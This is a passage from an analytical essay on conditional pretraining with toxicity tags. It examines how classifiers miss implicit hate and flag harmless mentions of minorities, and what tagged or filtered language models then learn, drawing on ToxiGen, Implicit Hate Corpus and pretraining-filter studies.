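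Unreliable labels could have inflated the miss rates in the ToxiGen column, although Davinci003 flagged 91% of the same sentences, which suggests that most of them were recognisably toxic. Davinci003 might instead flag almost anything negative about a minority. The table can't rule this out because it covers only toxic texts. For the same reason, it doesn't show false positives, and a classifier that flagged every text would have a miss rate of zero.

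Not every tagger misses implicit text more often than explicit text. OpenAI's Moderation missed 73% of the explicit tweets, slightly more than it missed in ToxiGen. This may be because it flags violations of a content policy, and swearing alone isn't one.

All five classifiers did worse on implicitly toxic text that GPT-3.5 wrote, letting through between 58% and 97% of it, depending on the classifier.

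Toxic text that a tagger misses may get no tag rather than a clean one, because Prabhumoye and colleagues left chunks with middling scores untagged. The miss rates don't show how many missed texts would fall in that band. But implicit toxicity can score below 0.1, low enough for their clean tag. Perspective gave scores of 0.030 and 0.053 to two toxic replies that Wen and colleagues print as examples, one of which defends child labour during the Industrial Revolution.

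Neither Hartvigsen and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested Detoxify, the tagger in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. However, Detoxify gave a high score to the claim that women are less smart than men, and Korbak and colleagues set a very strict threshold of 0.00056, so a stereotype avoids the toxic tag only if its score is almost zero. Detoxify at this threshold may therefore miss much less implicit toxicity than Perspective did, while tagging many harmless sentences as toxic. This is a guess, and measuring recall would require scoring labelled implicit text at that exact threshold, since a result at 0.5 would be of little use.

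*Safety Pretraining* (2025) measured its tagger's recall on educational web pages, not on a dataset of implicit hate. It held out some of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored and checked what share of the unsafe ones the tagger found. Recall was 95% when a score of 1 or more counted as unsafe, and 75% when the cut-off was 3, the score the rubric gives to stereotypes and prejudiced remarks.

So the tagger scored a quarter of the moderately to highly unsafe texts too low. This is a respectable result, but it is hard to derive a miss rate for stereotypes from it, because the 75% also covers sexual content, violence and mentions of self-harm. In addition, a stereotype scored 1 or 2 counts as a miss at the higher cut-off, although a developer who tagged everything from 1 upwards would still catch it.

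Another problem is that the taggers were scored against GPT-4o-mini's labels. If GPT-4o-mini missed an insinuation, a tagger that also missed it was counted as correct. ToxiGen can't serve as an independent check because the smaller classifiers were trained on some of its sentences. Recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus would be more useful, as long as its labels came from people.

Older tools did far worse on the same web pages. At the cut-off of 3, a profanity checker found 9% of the unsafe texts, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, found 26%. The gap is partly due to different definitions of harm, since profanity checkers aren't designed to detect risky medical advice. Llama 3.1-8B, a general language model of the same size as Llama Guard, found 78% when given the rubric, slightly more than the team's chosen tagger. But it also produced many false positives,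 such as an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade, which it scored 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

### Better taggers and their false positives

Defenders of tagging can reply that these are the faults of particular classifiers, and that a developer can train a better one. Hartvigsen and colleagues offer some support. They fine-tuned HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa on ToxiGen and measured the AUC before and after:

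| Test set | HateBERT | ToxDectRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 to 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 to 0.66 | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, human-checked test set | 0.57 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

The overall gain reported on the three human-written datasets, 7 to 19%, is HateBERT's gain in AUC, measured in percentage points. ToxDectRoBERTa gained only 5 to 9 points.

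Both classifiers improved on every test, but they started from a very low level. Even after fine-tuning, HateBERT had an AUC of only 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which means it ranks a harmless text above a hateful one about a third of the time. A tagger this weak would give the clean tag to a lot of implicit hate or the toxic tag to a lot of harmless text, depending on the threshold. The much higher scores on ToxiGen suggest that the classifiers mainly learned to recognise the kind of sentence GPT-3 writes when prompted with examples. Noisy labels may also have held them back, because the team trained them on the prompt labels.

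The miss rates from Wen and colleagues are better evidence for the defenders. The classifier fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke toxic replies, missed only 16% of the toxic posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus. It has 125 million parameters, about as many as Detoxify, so a tagger doesn't need to be large to detect implicit hate. Training data seems to matter more. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier of this size on the same conversations plus 4,000 toxic replies that language models had written and people had labelled. Its recall on toxic text from GPT-3.5 was 82%, compared with 36% for the classifier trained on the conversations alone. Its recall on the conversations didn't fall. Some of the added replies came from GPT-3.5, so unfamiliar text would be a harder test.

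Davinci003 missed even less of ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus, with no special training for the task. A language model that can recognise most implicit hate could label the whole corpus, but this would take a lot of compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes a project in which a language model adds short moral reflections to pretraining documents. Writing these for 51.4 million documents took about 13,000 GPU-hours, while scoring a much larger pool of 1.15 trillion tokens with a small safety classifier took about 579. Writing a reflection takes longer than giving a score, but the difference still shows why developers prefer to have a language model label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it.

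The *Safety Pretraining* team combined a small classifier with a language model, but Minder and colleagues used only the small classifier that the team had released. In an audit published in August 2026, they had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that this classifier had scored 5, its highest level of harm. Only 2.7% kept the 5, and Claude rated 61% benign, with a score of 0 or 1. Typical false positives were domain registration records, spam, safety data sheets for chemicals, and source code. Claude also lowered the scores of 98% of the documents that the classifier had scored 4 and 85% of those it had scored 3.

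Claude's verdicts are open to dispute, since Claude is also a language model and may apply the word "severe" more sparingly than GPT-4o-mini did. But that wouldn't explain why the classifier rated a domain record as highly harmful. Its training is a more likely cause. To miss as little harmful text as possible, *Safety Pretraining* counted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones when training its larger classifiers. A classifier trained this way will flag text on weak evidence of harm. Severe documents are also rare. The classifier gave a 5 to only about 1% of the corpus, so even a small error rate on the harmless majority can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

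False positives did little damage for Minder and colleagues, because a harmless document just received a reflection it didn't need, and they deliberately added reflections to many harmless documents. False positives matter more with a toxicity tag, because much of the text this classifier tagged as toxic would be spam and source code, which changes what a model can learn from the tag.

The audit therefore weakens the reply without refuting it. A small classifier can learn from a language model's labels and still judge text much less carefully than a language model does. But the audit provides little evidence about implicit toxicity, because it covered only documents that the classifier had scored 3 or higher. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure false negatives below that threshold. Out of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, Claude raised only three to a 5, so the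 classifier rarely underrates the severity of documents it has already flagged. But a politely worded stereotype that it failed to notice would be among the other 95% of the corpus, with a score of 0, 1 or 2, which the audit didn't sample.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this unsampled part. Let $F$ be the share of documents that the classifier flags, $p$ the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and $m$ the share of unflagged documents that are harmful. Then

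$$\text{recall} = \frac{F\,p}{F\,p + (1-F)\,m}.$$

Here $F$ is 4.7%. If "harmful" means that Claude gives a score of 3 or more, the audit results are compatible with a $p$ of about 10% to 38%. If $p$ is 20%, for example, recall is about 91% when one unflagged document in 1,000 is harmful, but only about 50% when one in 100 is. The difference between those two rates of harmful documents would be hard to notice when browsing the corpus.

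Measuring $m$ wouldn't take a huge effort. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged documents, about the size of each audit sample, would contain on average one harmful document in the first case and ten in the second. That is enough for a rough estimate of overall recall. Implicit hate is only part of the harmful material, so estimating recall for it alone would need a larger sample, or one that concentrates on documents that mention the targeted groups. People who know the relevant codes would also have to read at least some of the sample, or the audit would repeat the mistake that ToxiGen's annotators made with MGTOW.

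## What a model learns from harmful text that carries the clean tag

The tagger can miss a polite stereotype and mark the text as clean. The model then learns that text tagged as clean sometimes contains such stereotypes. A short calculation gives a first estimate of how often.

### The share of harm under the clean tag

Suppose a corpus consists of segments that are explicitly toxic, implicitly toxic or harmless. Let $p_e$, $p_i$ and $p_h$ be the shares of the three kinds, $r_e$ and $r_i$ the tagger's recall on explicit and implicit toxicity, and $f$ the share of harmless segments that it flags. Flagged segments get the toxic tag and all others get the clean tag. The share of implicit toxicity among the segments with the clean tag is then

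$$P(\text{implicit} \mid \text{clean tag}) = \frac{p_i\,(1-r_i)}{1-(p_e r_e + p_i r_i + p_h f)}.$$

The numerator is the implicit toxicity that the tagger missed, and the denominator is all the text it didn't flag. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of segment | Number | Share flagged | Toxic tag | Clean tag | Share of clean-tagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 200 | 0.21% |
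| Implicit | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1,600 | 1.65% |
| Harmless | 96,000 | 1% | 960 | 95,040 | 98.14% |
| All | 100,000 | 3.16% | 3,160 | 96,840 | 100% |

Explicit toxicity falls from 2% of the full corpus to 0.21% of the clean-tagged text, but implicit toxicity falls only from 2% to 1.65%. As a result, implicit toxicity makes up 89% of the harmful text tagged clean, compared with half of the harmful text in the full corpus.

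The tagger flags only about 3% of the corpus, so the denominator is close to 1 and the remaining share is roughly the original frequency times the miss rate. Wen and colleagues measured a recall of about 28% for Perspective on ToxiGen. At that recall, implicit toxicity would fall to 1.49%. The best small classifier in their comparison caught 84% of the toxic posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which would lower the share to 0.33% if false positives stayed at 1%.

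A share of 1.65% adds up over many outputs. If a model reproduced these proportions, a set of 25 outputs would have a 34% chance of including at least one implicitly toxic segment, compared with 40% for a model trained without tags. For explicit toxicity, the chance would fall from 40% to 5%.

The 1.65% is also an average over every topic, including cooking and car repair. If a prompt about a minority leads an untagged model to write a polite insult 20% of the time and something harmless otherwise, the clean tag would reduce the insults to about 17%, assuming the same recall and false positive rate.

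An audit of real web text gives a very rough check on how much harmful text filters miss. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected 257,210 sentences that none of four pretraining filters had flagged. MD-Judge, a safety classifier built on a language model, labelled 2,948 of them, or 1.1%, as harmful in its category for representation and toxicity. That rate is of the same order of magnitude as the one in the invented example, but every sentence came from a document in which a filter had flagged something else, so the sample does not represent web text in general. MD-Judge may also have been wrong about many of the sentences. In a smaller sample, human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that MD-Judge and two similar classifiers flagged.

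The reasoning behind the formula isn't specific to text. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, show that an image generator trained on partly wrong labels learns a mixture of the true classes. Applied to the clean tag, with $k$ standing for the true kind of text and $x$ for a segment, the mixture is

$$P(x \mid \text{clean tag}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{clean tag})\,P(x \mid k).$$

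*Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) had already described this problem for an older type of image generator. When some training labels are wrong, standard training leads the generator to produce images that don't match the requested label.

Real taggers miss some implicit remarks more often than others, but the mixture formula assumes that a tagger's errors depend only on the true kind of text, so that every implicit remark is equally likely to be missed. Suppose the 2,000 implicit segments consist of 1,000 stereotypes with a recall of 35% and 1,000 coded remarks with a recall of 5%. The tagger still misses 1,600 segments in total, but 950 of them are coded remarks. The text under the clean tag therefore overrepresents the kinds of implicit toxicity that the tagger detects least often.

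This also limits the ways to correct for wrong labels. Na and colleagues do so by estimating how often one class is mislabeled as another. But if "toxic" is a single class, no single error rate describes a tagger that catches 90% of explicit toxicity and 20% of implicit toxicity.

### How the recipe changes the numbers

Lowering the threshold helps only if the tagger scores implicit toxicity higher than harmless text on average. A tagger that flagged segments at random would leave implicit toxicity at 2% of the clean-tagged text, however many it flagged. Suppose a very strict threshold, like the one Korbak and colleagues used, raised recall to 99% on explicit and 70% on implicit toxicity while flagging 30% of harmless text. Implicit toxicity would fall to 0.88% of the clean-tagged text, but about nine tenths of the toxic-tagged text would be harmless, so the toxic tag would be a poor sign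 of toxicity.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied a similar trade-off when they removed medical text from pretraining data. They found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets a low threshold and trains a large enough model, but more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else. Tagging does less of this damage because the flagged text stays in the training data and the model can still learn from it, though clean generation then draws on a narrower range of text.

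The amount of text each tag covers also affects the tagger's recall. Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences, so their tagger had no access to the surrounding context. Suppose a paragraph describes a refugee family moving into a street and the next sentence is "There goes the neighbourhood." A reader would recognise the hostility, but Detoxify would score the sentence alone as a harmless idiom. The language model trains on the sentence together with the earlier paragraph, so it learns that this remark can count as clean in that context. The damage should therefore appear mainly when a prompt supplies a similar context, and less when the model generates text without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues found that sentence tags worked much better than document tags, but they judged this by Detoxify's scores, so the finding may not hold for remarks that Detoxify misses.

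Longer samples preserve the context, but the remark becomes a smaller share of the text. A sample of 2,000 tokens, the size that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, holds about 80 sentences of 25 tokens each. A one-sentence insinuation would make up little more than 1% of the sample, and the whole sample could easily carry the clean tag. The model may still learn from so little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short fragments in English documents.

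Tags on long samples also carry information about the source. In the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues, 18% of samples from one collection of books and 11% from a collection of stories scored 0.5 or above for toxicity, compared with less than 1% for Wikipedia, scientific papers and program code. So a model can learn that clean text tends to read like an encyclopedia and toxic text like fiction. This may reduce polite prejudice if encyclopedias contain less of it, even when the tagger can't recognise it. Recall on isolated sentences, which benchmarks such as ToxiGen measure, is therefore a poor guide to recall on long samples from mixed sources.

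Prabhumoye and colleagues leave segments with middling scores untagged, so implicit toxicity's share of the clean-tagged text depends on how many segments of each kind score below the lower threshold. Suppose 36% of harmless segments, 15% of implicit segments and 1% of explicit segments do. The 36% is close to the overall share in their corpus. In the invented corpus, the clean tag would then cover 34,560 harmless, 300 implicit and 20 explicit segments, and implicit toxicity would make up 0.86% of them. If implicit toxicity scored no higher than harmless text, leaving the middle band untagged wouldn't reduce implicit toxicity's share, which would stay at about 2%.

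If recall at the upper threshold were the same 20%, another 1,300 implicit segments would fall into the untagged band. The model still trains on them as ordinary text, and they influence what it writes when someone prompts it without a tag.

A recipe that tags only harmful text, as *Safety Pretraining* does, has no clean tag, so a stereotype that the tagger misses looks like any other untagged passage. The way the recipe uses its tag at generation may compensate for these misses. The tag takes up about 5% of positions in flagged text, so a model that had learned the tagger's flagging rates exactly would give the tag a probability of about 4.5% after explicit toxicity ($0.05 \times 0.9$), 1% after implicit toxicity and 0.05% after harmless text. SafeBeam drops the candidate texts with the highest tag probability, so a stereotype could be among the first dropped when most other candidates are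 harmless, even though the tagger had caught only a fifth of such stereotypes.

Conditional training has no such ranking step, so in the invented example a recall of 20% reduces implicit toxicity by only about 17%. But SafeBeam loses its advantage when the tagger never flags a code, because the model then doesn't learn to predict the tag for it. If the tagger often flags harmless statements about the same group, SafeBeam may drop those too.

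### What false positives teach

In the invented example, 960 harmless segments are tagged toxic, making up 30% of the text with that tag. They would probably do little damage if their topics were random, but taggers often flag harmless mentions of minorities, as Perspective did with 46% of the positive statements in *HateCheck*.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 96,000 harmless segments mention such a group, and that the tagger flags 46% of them but only 0.4% of the other harmless text. Harmless text about these groups would then make up about 2.3% of the clean-tagged text, compared with 4% of the whole corpus. A model that reproduced these proportions would, when asked for clean text, write harmless text about the groups little more than half as often as it appears in the corpus.

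What remains could also be more hostile. Return to the prompt that leads an untagged model to write a polite insult 20% of the time and something harmless 80% of the time. If the tagger flags 20% of the insults and 46% of the harmless statements, the clean tag *raises* the share of insults:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.54} \approx 27\%.$$

This happens whenever the tagger flags harmless statements about a group more often than it flags polite insults about them. It is unclear whether any real tagger does this. Perspective caught 85% of the implicit insults in *HateCheck*, so the clean tag would have helped on that test suite. Its much lower recall on ToxiGen can't be compared with the 46%, because both rates have to come from the same text.

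The concern about minorities predates pretraining with toxicity tags. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several detoxification methods on a medium-sized GPT-2 model. One method fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments, another (PPLM) uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states during generation, and a third (GeDi) combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

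PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in mainstream English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength.

Xu and colleagues gave detoxified models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Quality fell further on the African-American English prompts, mostly because the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

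Xu and colleagues attribute these biases to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so both the dialect and the names of the groups become associated with toxicity. Xu and colleagues predicted that models trained with control codes would probably show the same biases, but they didn't test any. The prediction is plausible for Korbak and colleagues' method, because Detoxify was trained on the same public dataset that Xu and colleagues took their labelled comments from.

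Tags could still do less damage than the 2021 methods. Tagging keeps the flagged text in the training data, so a tagged model may predict African-American English quite well without the clean tag but badly with it. Comparing a model's perplexity on the same harmless tweets with and without the clean tag would measure this effect.

More recent studies test the filters that developers apply to pretraining data, not models trained with tags. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less well represented in the data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that many open pretraining corpora already underrepresent and misrepresent African-American English, even without counting the effect of automated filters. If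 a tagger tags some of this small amount as toxic, little is left under the clean tag.

Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters in the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The three safety classifiers in the audit showed similar gaps. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%), because it has no words aimed at transgender people. For mentions of Central Americans, the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3%, while a toxicity classifier used in the Dolma pretraining recipe flagged 8.1% and HateBERT flagged 0.4%.

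These figures are alarming, but they don't transfer directly to toxicity tags. The rates cover only sentences that were already flagged, so they are much higher than they would be for all mentions of a group. The largest gaps also come from a word list and safety classifiers, which are less similar to Detoxify and Perspective than Dolma's classifier and HateBERT are. The trained toxicity classifiers also make stranger mistakes. For example, Dolma's flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it.

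The audit's human check supports the same conclusion. Annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. However, the sample had only 500 sentences, deliberately included many on which the systems disagreed, and was annotated by two linguistics students. The check is good evidence that the filters remove a lot of text people would keep, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the false positive rate for a whole corpus.

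False positives can also make a model less useful in ordinary conversation. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models that started training on tags and rewritten data earlier in pretraining refused harmless requests slightly more often when they generated with SafeBeam, but the answers they did give were more often helpful. The team suspects that early training ties the tag more closely to content that really is unsafe, which would explain the better answers but not the additional refusals.

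### Why the arithmetic may fail

The calculation so far assumes that a model reproduces the tagged text in exact proportion, and it ignores that developers usually change those proportions when generating. Korbak and colleagues sampled with settings that favour common continuations and discard the least likely tokens at each step. This probably suppresses slurs more than stereotypes, because a slur is often a single unlikely token, while a stereotype can consist entirely of common words.

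What the model learns from the tags is harder to predict. It may smooth out the tagger's errors, which could make the problem better or worse depending on which texts it treats as similar. If it treats everything that resembles flagged text as toxic, including the stereotypes that the tagger missed, implicit toxicity under the clean tag could fall close to zero. But it might instead learn the tag that each kind of text most often received. The tagger marked 80% of the implicit segments as clean, so the model would treat all 2,000 as clean, and they would make up 2.04% of its clean text, slightly more than their share of the untagged corpus.

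The training objective rewards the model for reproducing the tagger's judgments, including its mistakes. If the model gave stereotypes too little probability after a clean tag, it would predict the 1,600 missed segments badly, and training would raise that probability. A small model may not have the capacity to learn exactly which polite remarks the tagger marks as clean. A larger model could learn this more precisely, so any benefit from imprecise learning might shrink as models grow.

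Research on noisy labels is reassuring mainly about random errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes a well-known pattern in image classification, where networks learn the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. With enough training, the wrong labels can dominate. Pretraining usually uses each text only once or a few times, so the model has less opportunity to memorise individual errors. But if a tagger regularly marks polite stereotypes as clean, its errors follow a rule, and a model can learn that rule as easily as a correct one.

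Even random label errors can greatly weaken filtering. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their medical text classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels in 11% of cases. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, although further errors had less effect once there were many.

They also tested errors that weren't random, which are closer to the errors a tagger makes. They trained a weak classifier on top of a model with 13 million parameters and used its labels to train a stronger classifier on top of a model with 224 million. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one when the labels applied to individual tokens, but worse when they applied to whole documents.

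The result for tokens is the best evidence here that a learner can avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes, and gives some support to tagging small units of text. However, the learner was a simple classifier trained on fixed representations, which limited its ability to copy complicated errors. It was also based on a much larger model than its teacher, whereas Korbak and colleagues' language model had the same number of parameters as Detoxify. Medical text is also easier to recognise than implicit toxicity because it contains words like "catheter". Rathi and Radford note that toxicity is a harder case, since a model will have seen the words of toxic texts in harmless contexts.

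Some other training methods can group unlabelled text with labelled text. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), examples with a certain label update only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. This part seems to learn features that also help predict related unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn those features separately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refined the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. An analysis of the training updates found that unlabelled examples of the kind of text to be removed mostly changed the part of the network set aside for it. The method also handled labelling errors better than filtering did.

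Something similar could happen with toxicity tags if the features a model develops for abusive text also help it predict polite insults. But conditional training never deletes those features, and every stereotype tagged as clean teaches the model to use them after the clean tag too. So even a model that internally groups polite insults with open abuse might still produce polite insults when asked for clean text.

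*DETER* (2026) describes a comparable limit for a method that trains a model against a labelled set of medical documents. Documents that the classifier misses remain in ordinary pretraining, and the method can counteract what the model learns from them only if its effects extend beyond the labelled set. Similarly, how well toxicity tags counteract what a model learns from harmful text tagged as clean depends on how far their effect extends beyond the text that the tagger flagged.

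*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* provides the closest look inside tagged models. The researchers trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes separated the two most clearly when tags and rewritten data were present from the start of pretraining. Without the tags, starting early helped only slightly. The trend was similar in the first and middle layers, but separation was best in the last layer.

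This shows that tags change how a model represents text, but not that the model recognises harm the tagger missed. GPT-4o-mini labelled the probe data using the same safety rubric that guided the tagging, so a model that overlooks the same insinuations as GPT-4o-mini is still scored as correct.

Part of the improvement in the last layer also follows almost directly from how language models work. A model calculates the score for each possible next token, including the tag, as a linear function of its last-layer state. Any model that has learned to predict the tag must therefore have a direction in that layer that roughly separates flagged from unflagged text, and a linear probe can find it. The smaller effect without tags is more interesting because no tag could have created such a direction, but the rewritten data came from the same rubric.

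A more revealing test would run the probes on texts that GPT-4o-mini scored as unsafe but the cheaper tagger scored as safe. People would still need to label the insinuations that GPT-4o-mini also missed.

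## Results on implicit-hate benchmarks after changes to pretraining data

Researchers can also test what a model writes after a prompt about a minority, rather than examine its internal states. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with models trained on toxicity tags. The paper focuses on another method and includes MEDA and INST, the tagging methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues, only for comparison, but the comparison is direct evidence of how tagged models respond to ToxiGen.

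### Tagged models on ToxiGen prompts

Li and colleagues worked with Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They sampled 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, some toxic and some harmless, and another 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. For the tagged models, they put the clean tag before each prompt. They used Perspective to rate the models' outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

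| Model | ToxiGen prompts | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| No tags, with a written instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| MEDA with the clean tag | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST with the clean tag | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |

On ToxiGen prompts, toxicity was 54% lower with INST and 47% lower with MEDA than without tags. On the other prompts, it was only 3% lower with INST and 9% lower with MEDA. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the clean tag removed swearing but left prejudice.

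The result is encouraging, but Perspective's scores can't show whether stereotypes became rarer. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Perspective missed 72% of the toxic ToxiGen statements, so a model could write many polite stereotypes and still get a low score. Perspective also tends to flag harmless statements about minorities, so if the clean tag made the model change the subject, scores would fall sharply after ToxiGen's prompts, which are about minorities, and much less after web text on other topics. Xu and colleagues saw detoxified models change the subject after prompts in African-American English.

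The wording of the tag may also have had its own effect. Instructing an untagged model to be respectful and avoid stereotypes (second row) lowered the ToxiGen score by 22% and barely changed the other score, the same pattern as with the tags. A fairer control would put INST's sentence before the untagged model's prompts.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar comparison for tags that give a text's web address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address lowered the output's Detoxify toxicity scores, even for a model trained without such tags. The reduction was larger for the model trained with them, so training on the tags probably adds to the effect of the address's wording alone.

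Li and colleagues also seem to have tested somewhat different versions of the methods. They describe MEDA as adding Perspective's actual score to each sentence, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged samples of 2,000 tokens and found that exact scores worked much worse than rounded ones. Li and colleagues' INST model had a loss of 2.73, which means its perplexity was about 14% higher than the untagged model's. Prabhumoye and colleagues report an increase of less than 1% for one of their INST models. Their INST models also did much better on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations fell by 29% on average.

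Li and colleagues also do not say what text they used to train the tagged models. In the rest of the study, they used C4, a web corpus filtered for toxic content, either alone or mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. C4 alone would have contained little toxic text to tag. If 10% of the mix was 4chan posts, the right comparison would be an untagged model trained on the same mix, which scored 49.50 on ToxiGen and 46.08 on the other prompts. INST's reductions would be 62% and 35%. The ToxiGen result holds under either assumption, but the near-failure on the other prompts may hold only if the models were trained on C4 alone.

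Rescoring the outputs with a better classifier would settle some of this. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes such a setup for a model pretrained without toxicity tags, using ToxiGen prompts and a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen. In a comparison by Wen and colleagues, a classifier of this kind missed 34% of ToxiGen's toxic statements, less than half of Perspective's miss rate.

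### Recognising bias

A model that recognises stereotypes may still write them, so tests of recognition and generation can give different results. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested recognition on Social Bias Frames by putting 32 labelled posts in the prompt and having the model classify a new one. The four tasks were to classify whether a post was offensive, whether it was an intentional insult, whether it contained lewd language, and whether it offended a group or an individual. The prompts contained no tags.

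They report AUC, here the chance that the model scores a post with the label in question above a post without it. On their scale from 0 to 100, guessing gives 50. The averages over the four tasks were:

| Model | No tags | Filtering with replacement | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters, less data | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 357 million parameters, more data | 50.0 | 52.2 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
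| 1.3 billion parameters, less data | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 53.9 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, more data | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| 8.3 billion parameters | 54.7 | 61.0 | not tested | 61.7 |

Across the four smaller models, the average gain in AUC over the untagged model was 1.3% for INST, 1.4% for MEDA and 2.5% for filtering. These gains are relative, so INST's amounts to only about 0.7 points. MEDA's average is positive because of one model, and it did slightly worse than no tags in the other three.

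Most of these models scored barely above chance, and small changes to the training procedure affected scores by more than the reported gains. In the smallest set-up, MEDA scored 52.6 when 11% of the clean samples carried a tag and 47.6 when 90% did. The tests also don't measure only implicit toxicity, since one task concerns lewd language and many of the hateful posts in Social Bias Frames may contain profanity.

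The result is clearer for the largest model, whose AUC rose from 54.7 to 61.7 with INST, which is still poor but well above guessing. Filtering out the most toxic samples, without adding any tags, reached 61.0. Prabhumoye and colleagues attribute the tagged models' gains to having seen toxic and non-toxic samples with matching tags, but that can't explain why the filtered model did almost as well. For that model, they suggest that toxic sentences stand out because they are unfamiliar.

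The filter replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or above for toxicity with non-toxic ones. This kept the amount of training text constant, so any change in performance must come from the kind of text. In a separate experiment with a 357-million-parameter model, the team removed whole documents scoring above 0.5, including their harmless passages, and did not replace them. These made up 2.5% of all documents. The resulting model was 8% worse at detecting bias than one trained on all the documents.

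Removing 2.5% of the documents seems too small a change to cause an 8% loss. If the unfiltered model scored about 50, like the others of its size, an 8% loss would be four points, a drop from chance to slightly below it. One variant of MEDA lost 6% without removing any text. The 8% loss is therefore weak evidence that filtering harms recognition, and its contrast with the 2.5% gain is less informative than it looks.

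### Removing toxic documents

A stronger test of filtering needs models that can do the recognition task well. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted documents with Perspective scores above thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. An "inverse" filter deleted the *least* toxic documents instead. The models trained for the same number of steps, so the filters changed which text they trained on but not how much.

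To measure recognition, the team fine-tuned each model separately on Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate, then calculated its AUC on held-out examples. To measure generation, they prompted the models with RealToxicityPrompts and short templates that name a gender, race or religion. They sampled 25 continuations for each RealToxicityPrompts prompt and 50 for each template, and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it at least 0.5.

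The results for C4 include those for a filter that deletes every document containing a word from a list of obscenities. C4's creators originally used this filter, but Longpre and colleagues started from a version without it.

| Change to C4 | Text kept | ToxiGen AUC | DynaHate AUC, hardest round | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, identity templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 49.6% | 4.8% |
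| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 41.8% | 3.9% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Documents with listed words removed | 78.6% | 90.7 | 81.8 | 31.8% | 2.3% |

The fifth column gives the share of non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that led to at least one toxic continuation, and the last column gives the average share of continuations that were toxic.

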